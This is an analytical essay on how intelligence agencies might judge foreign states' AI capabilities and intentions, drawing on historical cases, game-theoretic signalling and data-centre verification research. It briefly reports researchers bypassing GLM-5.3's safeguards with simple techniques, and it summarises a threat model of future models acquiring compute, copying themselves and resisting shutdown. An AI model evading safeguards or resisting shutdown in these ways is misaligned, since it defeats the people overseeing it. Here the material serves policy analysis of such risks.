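British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain trusted his impressions of Hitler and was badly wrong. After meeting him in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler was a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". The British chiefs of staff instead counted German divisions and aircraft. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939.

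Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, chose an indicator in advance. He wrote in 1937 that he would not believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany abandoned the 1935 agreement limiting its navy. Germany did so in April 1939, a month after it invaded Czechoslovakia. Choosing the indicator early did not help him, because it was a step Germany could leave until last.

The selective attention account fits all three cases best. Costly behaviour explains part of what leaders concluded, though they often disagreed about what an action meant. Capabilities explain the agencies' conclusions well but the leaders' poorly. Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not assess whether the observers were right, so her study can't show which method works best. It also covers only Western democracies judging dictatorships. The Foreign Office, not the British chiefs of staff, was responsible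 for political intelligence, so the chiefs' reliance on weapon counts is weaker evidence than that of the American agencies.

Agencies that follow foreign AI would probably show the same habit. They can count chips and data centres and read CAISI's test scores, so they may infer a state's aims from those. Yarhi-Milo found that American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, and then used those estimates to infer intentions. This circular reasoning could easily recur. An analyst who assumes that Beijing wants AGI may conclude that it must have hidden chips, and a colleague may later cite those chips as proof that Beijing wants AGI.

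### Whether states can know one another's intentions

Some scholars think no method can reliably establish a state's intentions. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable basis for judging them. By intentions he means plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term, as distinct from goals. A state that wants only security may pursue it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals, so its goal does not reveal its plan.

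Rosato argues that outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence of a state's intentions, because only a handful of people know its plans for dealing with a major rival, even in a democracy, and they can lie if pressed. Some think that democracies are peaceful, or that states trust others with the same ideology, but he answers that Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. Others look for peaceful behaviour, but he replies that great powers rarely disarm much, that governments have been unable to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and that powerful states break the rules of the institutions they join. Aggressive states also have reason to look peaceful, and peaceful ones may want to look aggressive to deter attack. Because future intentions are even harder to know, he expects great powers to arm against one another whatever they currently intend.

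In a 2021 book, Rosato extended the argument to periods that historians associate with trust, including the end of the Cold War, and found that the great powers still mistrusted each other. Yarhi-Milo's evidence that Reagan changed his mind about Moscow does not refute this, because a president can come to trust a rival while his government keeps hedging.

Rosato's case is strongest against certainty about the distant future and weaker against useful knowledge of the next few months. Bick and Potter note that in the autumn of 2021 American agencies correctly anticipated a large Russian assault on Ukraine after obtaining specific intelligence on Moscow's plans. Preparing an assault of that size involves many people and much equipment, which gives spies something to find. A decision to train a model for military use might involve far fewer people.

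Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, replied to Rosato in the journal that had published his article. The most exact answer to pessimists like him is a mathematical model that Andrew Kydd had already developed, which Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, later tested in a laboratory. In the model, two states meet twice and choose each time whether to cooperate or compete. A benign state prefers cooperating with a cooperative partner to exploiting it, while a hostile state prefers to exploit it. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes illustrate the states' preferences with these payoffs:

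| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperating partner | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| Its partner exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, the first meeting has half the stakes of the second, and benign states cooperate at the first meeting while hostile ones compete. A benign state that cooperates has a 20% chance of meeting a benign partner and gaining 1 at the first meeting and 2 at the second. It has an 80% chance of losing 0.5 to a hostile partner. Its expected gain is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, compared with 0.1 from competing. A hostile state expects 0.2 from competing at once and only 0.1 from pretending to be benign, so it doesn't pretend, and each state's first move reveals its type.

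This works only when the stakes of the first meeting are neither too low nor too high relative to those of the second. Suppose the chance *t* that the other state is benign is below one half. If the first meeting has less than 2*t* times the stakes of the second, hostile states will find it worth pretending to be benign. If it has more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the stakes, benign states will not take the risk. At 20% trust, the first meeting must have between 40% and 67% of the second's stakes, and at 10% trust, between 20% and 25%. Some range always exists, which is Kydd's answer to the pessimists, but distrustful states have to judge the stakes very precisely.

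Yoder and Haynes found that benign players in the laboratory identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts, but much less often than they should have. Low initial trust also did more damage than Kydd's theory predicts. Governments would presumably find the stakes harder to judge than these players, who knew the payoffs.

Yoder's 2026 paper adds three reasons why a rising state has particular trouble showing that it is peaceful. A hostile rising state also has good reason to cooperate until it is stronger, so cooperation is weak evidence of peaceful intent. Most ways of showing good intentions, such as cutting forces, leave a peaceful state less safe, so it may avoid them. One action can also serve several purposes, so it may not reveal what the state wants. China's claims in the South China Sea, for example, might be about natural resources, national identity, shipping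 or regional military power, and the United States cares much more about the last two. Yoder concludes that reassurance can still work, but under narrower conditions than many scholars have assumed.

AI makes the last of these problems worse because it is dual-use. A Chinese chip factory could serve carmakers, the army or an attempt at AGI, and would look the same from a satellite in each case.

### What leaders say in public

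The theory of costly signals gives little weight to what leaders say, because statements are easy to make. Bick and Potter think American intelligence should give leaders' statements more weight. They argue that international institutions now restrain leaders less and that more countries are under personal rule. Under these conditions, a leader's public statements are increasingly commitments to his own public and to the elites whose support he needs.

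The main example is Vladimir Putin's long essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians, published in the summer of 2021, which alarmed American analysts without convincing them that an invasion was imminent. In an example from AI, China's leaders called for self-reliance in chips and AI through the 2010s, and many analysts dismissed these calls because they assumed China would not accept the costs. China then adopted sweeping industrial policies, settled for production standards that were good enough, and made its own 7-nanometre chips.

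Bick and Potter think that a consistent public account of a leader's ultimate aims, repeated over years, is a fairly good guide to intent. They accept that leaders bluff, and they think leaders often lie about the timing, scale and means of what they are about to do. Putin told President Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea, and days before he invaded Ukraine he told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that he would pull back troops.

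In Britain in the 1930s, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, studied Hitler's writings and German speeches and broadcasts. By mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. Neville Chamberlain relied on what Hitler told him in private about his next steps. Both men treated words as evidence of intent, but Vansittart used what Hitler told Germans.

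The proposal's examples, however, are mostly leaders who did roughly what they had said. To know how far to trust such statements, an analyst would also need to count the grand aims that leaders announced and then neglected, which Bick and Potter do not attempt. States also have reasons to misstate their aims. In Yoder's account, a state that is bargaining exaggerates how much it wants, while a rising state that fears opposition plays down its aims. A Chinese official who plays down AGI to foreign diplomats may therefore be less informative than one who tells provincial governments what to fund.

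The Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security proposes treating a written plan as a hypothesis rather than as proof. Analysts who obtain one should then give more weight to any costly behaviour that matches it, such as sustained training, procurement and engineering work. For AI, analysts would use a published strategy to decide which purchases and projects to look for, and would become more confident in the strategy only as they found them.

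### Is China trying to build AGI first?

The dispute about China's AI aims is between two hypotheses. One is that China's leaders are trying to build AGI before anyone else. The other is that they mainly want to spread useful AI through the economy and consider AGI secondary. An analyst who accepted the first would look for a concentrated and probably secret programme, while one who accepted the second would look at how factories, hospitals and ministries use AI.

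Chan's testimony clearly states the second view. He cites two national programmes, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, which both aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, research, education and government services. China's latest Five-Year Plan prioritises "embodied AI" (AI in robots and other machines), which is also a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. These programmes are fairly strong evidence because they direct China's own officials and money, so if they were a cover for a race to AGI, Beijing would be misdirecting its own bureaucracy on a huge scale.

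Spending is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, an average of over $160 billion each. A company trying to reach AGI first by the American method of using ever more compute would want to spend far more than Alibaba does.

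Chan acknowledges that Chinese companies are short of chips and capital, so they may be unable to spend more. A country that badly wanted AGI but lacked chips would also build efficient models and concentrate on applications while it waited for more. Low spending is therefore much better evidence of what China can do now than of what its leaders would do with more chips.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, take the AGI hypothesis more seriously. They argue from Chinese-language papers and policy documents that China is pursuing AGI by several routes, including brain-inspired and embodied AI, and that many Chinese scientists doubt language models alone will get there. If they are right, analysts who compare budgets for giant data centres are looking for the effort in the wrong place. Spending on robots would also be ambiguous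 evidence, since a state could fund them to raise factory output or because it believes general intelligence requires a body. Research of this kind shows that Chinese scientists and some of their funders want AGI, but it is weaker evidence that the top leadership has put AGI ahead of everything else.

China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, does not show which hypothesis is right either, because China would want its own chips under both. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls, but American export controls gave China a reason to want its own chips even if it cared little about AI. The aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, which US agencies attribute to China, is also inconclusive, because a country could claim the lead by having the best model or by using AI more than any other country.

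The evidence so far better supports the view that the Chinese government is now trying to spread useful AI than that it is racing to build AGI. But budgets and plans made during a chip shortage can't show whether its leaders would be willing to switch to that race if they thought they could win it.

### Open-weight models as state strategy

There is a related dispute over China's open-weight models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported on a seven-month joint investigation. They had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and had also received classified briefings. They found that Beijing deliberately uses open-weight releases to make the rest of the world more dependent on Chinese AI, and that it supports the effort with government policy and money.

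Some of the committees' evidence concerns the government itself. China's cabinet, the State Council, has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees also cite state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute, which help developers bear heavy losses while selling at very low prices. Researchers at a state academy have described an approach that combines cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make customers slow to leave.

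The State Council's directive is good evidence that Beijing wants Chinese models to spread abroad, but wanting influence doesn't necessarily mean wanting other countries to depend on those models. The explicit talk of binding customers comes from researchers, who may have been describing policy, recommending it or attributing a strategic purpose to what companies were already doing. The companies have their own reasons to release models openly. Chan points out that open release makes models popular with developers who care about cost, and a company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can still let others run its model on their own hardware.

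The committees also report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They see this as the point where a strategy of making users dependent starts to earn money, but any start-up that gives away a product to win customers must eventually charge some of them. The evidence is therefore stronger for a state policy of encouraging open release than for a single plan, directed from Beijing, to trap foreign users. The committees also recommend building an American alternative, so they had a policy to argue for.

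A strategy of dependence would fit the economic hypothesis better than the AGI one, since a government secretly racing to build the most powerful model would hesitate to give its best work away. But the committees also say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. That could mean officials had begun to see the models as strategic assets, or that companies wanted to charge for them.

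### Observations that would tell the hypotheses apart

An observation helps to decide between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives the AGI-first hypothesis a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that China has stopped releasing its best models. She thinks this had a 60% chance if China was racing for AGI and a 30% chance otherwise, since companies might also withhold models to make money. The odds double to 1 to 2, and her estimate rises to 33%. If she had instead learned of another chip factory, which she thought equally likely in either case, her estimate should have stayed at 20%.

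Some signs would be more informative than others.

| What to watch | Expected if China is racing for AGI | Expected if China mainly wants to spread useful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation of scarce chips | Officials reserve them for one or two developers' largest training runs | They go to cloud companies, industry and local governments |
| Orders to local officials | Little pressure to adopt AI quickly | Targets for the use of AI, with careers depending on them |
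| The best models | The state restricts access, even when developers lose money by it | Developers keep publishing them or sell access widely |
| Leading researchers | They stop publishing and move to closed projects | They go on publishing and changing employers |
| Effect of more chips | Training runs grow much faster than services for customers | Most of the new chips run existing models for users |

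The last test is the most useful because it removes the shortage that makes present behaviour so hard to interpret. It may also come fairly soon, since Chan cites Nikkei reporting that Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Before that happens, analysts should write down what share of the new chips they expect to see in large training runs under each hypothesis. Otherwise hawks and doves could each read the result as confirming what they already believed, as Brzezinski and Vance did with Soviet actions in Africa.

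## The argument for tracking capability first

Rosato argues that outsiders can rarely be sure what a government intends. If so, an intelligence agency might do better to start with what that government can do. American officers have learned this method since the years after the First World War, and the CIA borrowed it when it began writing its own estimates.

### The early CIA essays

Under the army's older method, an officer estimated the enemy's mission and deduced from it what the enemy would do. Two 1956 essays in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's internal journal, discuss why the army abandoned this method and how far the CIA could copy its replacement. Critics thought the old method encouraged officers to attempt clairvoyance. An army instructor cited, in support, the German general von Kluck, who changed his mind four times in one day of the First World War and issued three different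 orders. Under the new method, the intelligence officer listed the courses of action open to the enemy, and the commander tested his own plan against each of them.

The historian Abbot Smith wrote the first essay. He defined a capability as a course of action a foreign state could take that would affect American security, such as launching a general war, rather than as a stock of weapons. Smith thought analysts could list such actions with little guesswork, whereas predicting what a state would do was useful but dangerous.

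He also separated gross capabilities, which ignore any opposition, from net capabilities, which allow for it. The simulated network that Kimi K3 broke into had no defenders, so the test measured something close to a gross capability. To judge whether a state could black out a real power grid, analysts would also have to know how well the grid's operators defend it. Smith complained that military custom discouraged intelligence officers from studying their own side. An agency today could have the same problem if it knew Chinese models well but little about American power companies.

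Smith thought analysts still had to consider intentions. A large state can do so many things that an estimate has to omit most of them, and analysts choose what to omit largely by judging what the state wants. Britain could have conquered Iceland in the 1950s, but American analysts ignored the possibility because conquest would have served no British aim. Because aims change, Smith advised analysts to reject many actions as improbable but none as impossible. He also wanted policymakers to see several alternatives, with reasons, and not only the one that analysts thought most likely.

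The second essay, whose author's name the CIA has withheld, is a qualified defence of the army's method. The author complained that officers filled their lists with remote possibilities, and that lazy ones made a single forecast and did not update it. Germany's options against the Normandy landings narrowed continuously between September 1943 and June 1944, so a list from the start of that period would have misled the Allies by the end. The author also criticised officers who planned only for the enemy's most dangerous option, because they were assuming the enemy would choose it. The essay ends by recommending that estimates cover intentions as well, with strict tests of the evidence because an enemy may be trying to deceive.

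Neither author, then, would have relied on capability alone. The case for putting it first has four premises:

1. Outsiders can observe capabilities, whereas leaders can hide their intentions.
2. States need a long time to build capabilities, but leaders can change their intentions overnight.
3. Missing a real threat costs more than raising a false alarm.
4. Some capabilities endanger other countries whatever their owner intends, through accident, theft or loss of control.

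### How much of AI capability outsiders can see

The first premise fits large data centres best. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, estimates how small a site can be before it blends in with ordinary buildings. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | What a satellite might notice |
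|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

In one trial, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. That result applies to sites nobody is trying to hide. If a government does try to hide one, outsiders cannot rule out a site with computing power equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. They can use chip production records to put an upper limit on its size. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in their count to an owner, and could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

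However, hiding a site is expensive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that this would make sense only if its main purpose were concealment. Chips need frequent repairs during a large training run, and the repair work might reveal the site. A data center in a mine would be easier to maintain, and builders could disguise the construction as civil engineering.

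The site would also need electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. They point out that some naval reactors produce that much, so a state might generate the power secretly. Investigators could still learn of such a site from spies, whistleblowers or the companies that supply its specialised parts. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites, which makes inspections less useful.

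An agency that finds a data centre still does not know what the developer has made there. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that the parameters of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but they can run it on a few. A military unit could therefore receive a powerful model without any new building, shipment or rise in power use.

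Public evidence also helps only if someone pays attention to it. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before its sudden fame in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares. The company had been publishing its models, so the evidence was public. Gul counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, so an agency that follows only the three or four best known could overlook another company like DeepSeek.

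So the premise holds for large stocks of compute and for models that outsiders can test, but not for unreleased models. To learn what an unreleased model can do, an agency needs a source inside the company or an intercepted message, the same kinds of sources that would reveal a leader's plans.

### Whether capability still changes slowly

Because a navy takes decades to build, an analyst who watches the shipyards has years of warning, even though a new leader can redirect the navy in a day. AI models improve much faster than navies do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time a person would need for it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses these measurements to report that this length doubles every 3.9 months for the best open-weight models, which makes it more than eight times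 longer in a year, and every 5.5 months for closed models.

Relative capability can also change within months. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. In early December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Six days earlier, Ahmed had warned that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. That forecast may still prove right. An agency that reports once a year could miss a change in either direction.

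Progress in training methods makes capability quicker to acquire and also harder to detect. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and developers use all of the saving to cut the number of chips. The number needed after *t* years is 100,000 / *f*ᵗ, where *f* is the yearly factor. It would fall below 10,000, where data centres start to become hard to detect by satellite, in about two years and one month at the slow rate and in less than seven months at the fast rate.

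An open-weight release removes the building time for a state that only wants to use a model. A government with a one-gigabit internet connection could download a terabyte in a little over two hours. If it already had the few chips needed to run the model, other countries would have almost no warning between the release and when that government could use it. Their warning would have to come from the developer's progress before the release, and that progress probably took place in another country.

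Other parts of AI capability still develop slowly. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, and armed forces need years to absorb a new technology. An agency can still expect long warning of a new chip industry, and perhaps of an army that uses AI throughout its operations.

Intentions can also be steadier than the second premise allows. Beijing has been trying to spread AI through its economy since at least 2017. That aim has stayed much the same while Chinese developers have replaced their best models many times, with capabilities changing within months. In this case, the usual contrast between stable capabilities and changeable intentions is reversed. A long-held aim may still change suddenly, but a model's abilities now can too.

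### What a false alarm costs

The third premise is about how to act under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that a foreign capability will cause harm if a government does nothing, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of reacting. If reacting would prevent the whole loss, the government should react when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a cyberattack on a country's hospitals and power companies would cost it $100 billion, and defences against one state would cost $2 billion (both numbers are invented). The government should pay for the defences if the chance of an attack is above 2%. The premise is right in the sense that missing the attack costs fifty times as much as a false alarm, so the government should accept many false alarms.

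Now suppose that an ally and a rival both have a model capable of the attack.

| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it attacks | 0.1% | 5% |
| Expected loss | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Cost of defences | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Should the government react? | No | Yes |

The two states have the same capability and could do the same damage. The government reacts to only one of them because it thinks that one is more likely to attack, so its estimate of the threat again includes a probability of hostile intent.

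A government that wanted to track only capability could avoid judging intent by assuming that every state will do the worst it can, but if it faced a hundred such capabilities, it would then have to spend $200 billion. Colonel Sanford Kirtland made a related point in a 1954 thesis that the CIA journal reviewed. He argued that the United States had lost the overwhelming superiority it needed to prepare for everything an enemy could do, and so had to estimate what the enemy would probably do.

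Very large losses cause a different problem. If the loss in the example were $100 trillion, the government should react to any probability above 0.002%. Nobody can tell a 0.001% chance of attack from a 0.003% chance, so the rule would give almost no guidance. It would also seem to justify reacting to nearly anything.

The premise is more useful for cheap measures. If watching a country's AI costs $10 million a year and would give enough warning to prevent the loss, it is worth doing if the yearly probability of that loss is at least about 0.01%. On these numbers the government should watch the ally too, but not build defences against it. Some defences work against every attacker. When a government helps hospitals repair their software, it can add together the risks from all hostile states and criminals without knowing which of them will attack. But it has to judge a particular state's intent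 before it imposes sanctions, moves troops or sabotages a data centre, because those measures affect only that state and may provoke it.

### The missile gap

American intelligence on Soviet missiles in the late 1950s is the main counterexample to putting capability first. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Senator John F. Kennedy and other politicians warned that the United States was falling behind.

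By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecasts, and they began to count launchers. A CIA history in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* compares these forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
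| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The actual gap favoured the United States. Greg Thielmann writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union in those years. The scare was still expensive, because it led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

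Thielmann blames the habit of counting what the Soviet Union could deploy instead of what it probably would. That explains the 1957 estimate fairly well. The agencies knew a good deal about the missile, because they had monitored its test flights and photographed the test site, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was making. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's estimating board, drafted a note in 1961 admitting that the agencies would rather have given no numbers but felt they had to because the threat was so grave. They also decided that a lack of evidence of deployment did not mean that no missiles had been deployed.

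Analysts of foreign AI could easily do the same. A benchmark, like a test flight, shows how well one system performs, not how widely it is used. Leaders may also exaggerate. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. In 1959, CIA analysts accepted a Soviet claim to be mass-producing ICBMs.

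Defenders of capability-first analysis can reply that the agencies went wrong because they had too little information about capability, and that they corrected the error by getting more. In August 1960, the first successful Corona spy satellite flight produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. In 1961, Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, a source in the Soviet defence ministry, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the agencies' estimate from that September, which cut their figure for current launchers to between 10 and 25 and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The true number for mid-1963 was 91.

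In the same estimate, the agencies kept their figure of 250 to 300 launchers for Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. The new photographs confirmed this figure. If studying capability always led to alarm, one would expect the agencies to have exaggerated it too.

The defenders can also point out that the estimate of February 1960 was partly about intent. In January, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had told Congress that the agencies were now looking at what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. The agencies assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a force big enough to deter the United States or strike first. The Air Force's intelligence chief assumed that they wanted decisive superiority, and his long-range forecasts were higher. Both sides had guessed at Soviet aims and expressed the guess as a number of launchers. The reviewer of Kirtland's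 thesis had already warned in 1956 that an analyst might mistake speculation about intentions for solid data on capabilities.

The reply is good, and it makes the missile gap a weaker argument for studying intentions than critics suppose. Asking about intentions in 1960 did not correct the estimate. The Soviet Union had few missiles because its leaders had decided, in about 1958, to deploy only a handful of the clumsy first model and wait for a better one. American analysts learned of that decision after satellites had shown how few missiles were deployed.

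This reply is only partly reassuring for AI. Bird and Bird describe the agencies' 1961 task as proving a negative, which they could do only by photographing every place where launchers might be. A government that suspects a rival of hiding an AGI data centre can try something similar if the site is large. It can also look for side effects. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, worked out that a big Soviet programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and could not explain why nobody had seen signs of them. But satellites cannot show that a company has no better model on its servers, so a mistaken belief in a hidden model could last much longer than belief in the missile gap did.

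### Danger without hostile intent

The first three premises concern states that might choose to do harm, but the fourth also applies to states that never would. Barnett argues that a catastrophically dangerous model would threaten every country, no matter where a developer built it. He includes models that could do great damage directly, help build one that could, or be modified to do either.

Theft is the simplest case. During training, developers keep many copies of a model on different machines, and a thief needs only one. If the owner discovers the theft or decides the model was a mistake, deleting its own copies will not remove any that were stolen. The owner will also struggle to convince other governments that no copies remain, because nobody has yet found a reliable way to verify deletion. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, whether the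 developer published it or a thief leaked it.

In the invented example, the risk of theft changes the decision about the ally. Suppose there is a 3% chance that criminals will steal the ally's model and use it for the same $100 billion attack. The total chance of harm rises from 0.1% to about 3.1%, and the expected loss rises to about $3.1 billion. That is more than the $2 billion cost of defences, although the ally's intentions have not changed.

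A developer can create a similar danger by publishing a model. Z.ai may have meant no harm when it released GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques, and hackers presumably could too. The danger from hacking therefore already exists, while loss of control is more speculative. Barnett describes future models that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. If such a model escaped, no one's intentions, including its owner's, would limit the damage.

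Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows exactly which abilities would make a model catastrophically dangerous, or how to measure them reliably, so a government may recognise the threshold only after a developer has crossed it. He concludes that governments should act early and should track AI progress abroad, partly to see when rivals approach dangerous thresholds. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to be able to halt AI development, which may make him more willing than others to accept the downsides of early action. But tracking is a modest step, and worth taking even if he overrates the danger.

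A state's choices still matter even when hostile intent is set aside. Two countries with equally powerful models can pose very different risks if one guards its models well and tests them before release while the other does neither. An agency worried about accidents and theft should therefore study how foreign developers protect their models, who can access them, and what officials do when something goes wrong. Outsiders can partly observe much of this conduct, and friendly governments may answer questions about it.

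### Which premises hold for AI

The fourth premise is the strongest for AI, because software is so easy to copy that criminals in one country can get hold of a model that another country guarded carelessly. A government therefore has reason to watch any state with a dangerous model, including its allies. The first two premises hold mainly for AI's physical infrastructure. An agency can count large data centres and expect years of warning about chip factories, but it may not see a new model and may have little time to respond once the model exists.

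The third premise justifies watching many countries and building defences that work against any attacker, but it is not enough to determine which country a government should confront. In the invented example, that choice depended on the rival's 5% and the ally's 0.1%, which no test of either country's models could have produced.

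## The argument for weighing intent, and the formula that multiplies the two

A government that looked only at capability could not explain why it fears some powerful states and trusts others. The argument for weighing intent as well has three premises:

1. Most states that could do serious harm have no wish to, so they are not threats.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology, so a state's ability to use it reveals little about what the state will use it for.
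3. Analysts have limited time, and a list based on capability alone would give them too many states to follow.

### Capable states with no hostile purpose

British and French nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but the United States does not plan its defences around them. In 1985 the political scientist Stephen Walt built a theory on cases like this. According to a summary by the National Defence College (2021) of the United Arab Emirates, Walt argued that states respond to threats rather than to power itself. They judge a threat by another state's overall strength, proximity, offensive forces and offensive intentions.

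This reasoning is dangerous because a government may stop preparing for an attack when it thinks it understands its adversary. Israel did so before Hamas attacked it from Gaza on 7 October 2023. The Week's *Israel believed Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar was a 'pragmatist'* (2025) reports that an Israeli military inquiry found the army had misread intelligence on Hamas for years and had believed the group's leader did not want a war.

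That failure is a reason to judge intent more carefully, but not to ignore it. According to DW, the inquiry found that Israel had misjudged Hamas's capabilities too. The lesson the army drew also depends on a judgement about aims. An Israeli military official told JNS that the country should remove a threat near its border rather than settle for temporary quiet when it faces "an enemy whose goal is your destruction". The official's rule does not apply to Egypt, which borders Israel and has a far stronger army than Hamas ever had, but has been at peace with Israel since 1979.

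### What a general-purpose technology reveals

A warship has few peaceful uses, so a state that builds one has revealed something about its plans. A dual-use model reveals much less, so an analyst has to look beyond its test scores to predict what a state will do with it.

Intent is most needed as evidence when the capability does not exist yet. In its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, reasoned that because advanced AGI had not arrived, national ambitions and programmes were a clue to which government was better organised to benefit from it. The memo names two Beijing research institutes that openly aim to achieve AGI. This is good evidence of the institutes' aims, but given Chan's distinction between Chinese developers and Chinese policymakers, it may not show what the policymakers intend.

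A general-purpose technology can also make intent harder to use as a guide. If a government can turn a model from defence to attack in an afternoon, how it uses the model today gives little warning of how it will use it tomorrow. But a serious attack still takes preparation that has little civilian purpose, such as mapping a foreign power grid, getting into its networks and training people to exploit that access. An agency that finds such preparations learns something about intent that it could not learn by testing the model. Better models will probably reduce the number of preparations an attack needs, leaving agencies with less evidence of intent to find.

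### Too many states to follow

Because governments can download open-weight models, a list of states with some capability for AI-assisted hacking would now include much of the world. Suppose an agency has 60 analysts and 30 states on its list. If it ignores intent and divides the analysts equally, it assigns two to China and two to New Zealand.

An agency that uses intent to shorten the list, however, may never correct a mistake. If it thinks a state is harmless, it collects little information about that state and so is unlikely to find evidence that it was wrong. An Israeli journalist quoted by DW says officials presented Gaza as a "secondary threat" compared with Hezbollah and Iran.

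Ranking by capability would not have prevented that, because Hezbollah and Iran also had much stronger forces than Hamas. A better safeguard is to keep some watch on every capable state and use intent to decide which ones to watch more closely. The agency in the example could assign one analyst to each of the 30 states and the other 30 analysts to the few governments whose aims worry it most. A single analyst might miss a lot but would have a chance of noticing a new government or a sudden interest in foreign power grids.

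### Singer's formula

If both capability and intent matter, an agency needs some way to combine them. The best-known way comes from the American political scientist J. David Singer, who published this formula in 1958:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer was writing about disarmament. If the formula is right, a state can stop its rival from feeling threatened by removing either its own weapons or its apparent hostility. Greenhough explains in *The origin of threat assessment* that Singer wanted states to hand their weapons to the United Nations rather than dismantle them. She points out that the Cold War threat instead ended when the hostile intent disappeared with the fall of the Soviet Union, even though most of the Soviet nuclear weapons remained.

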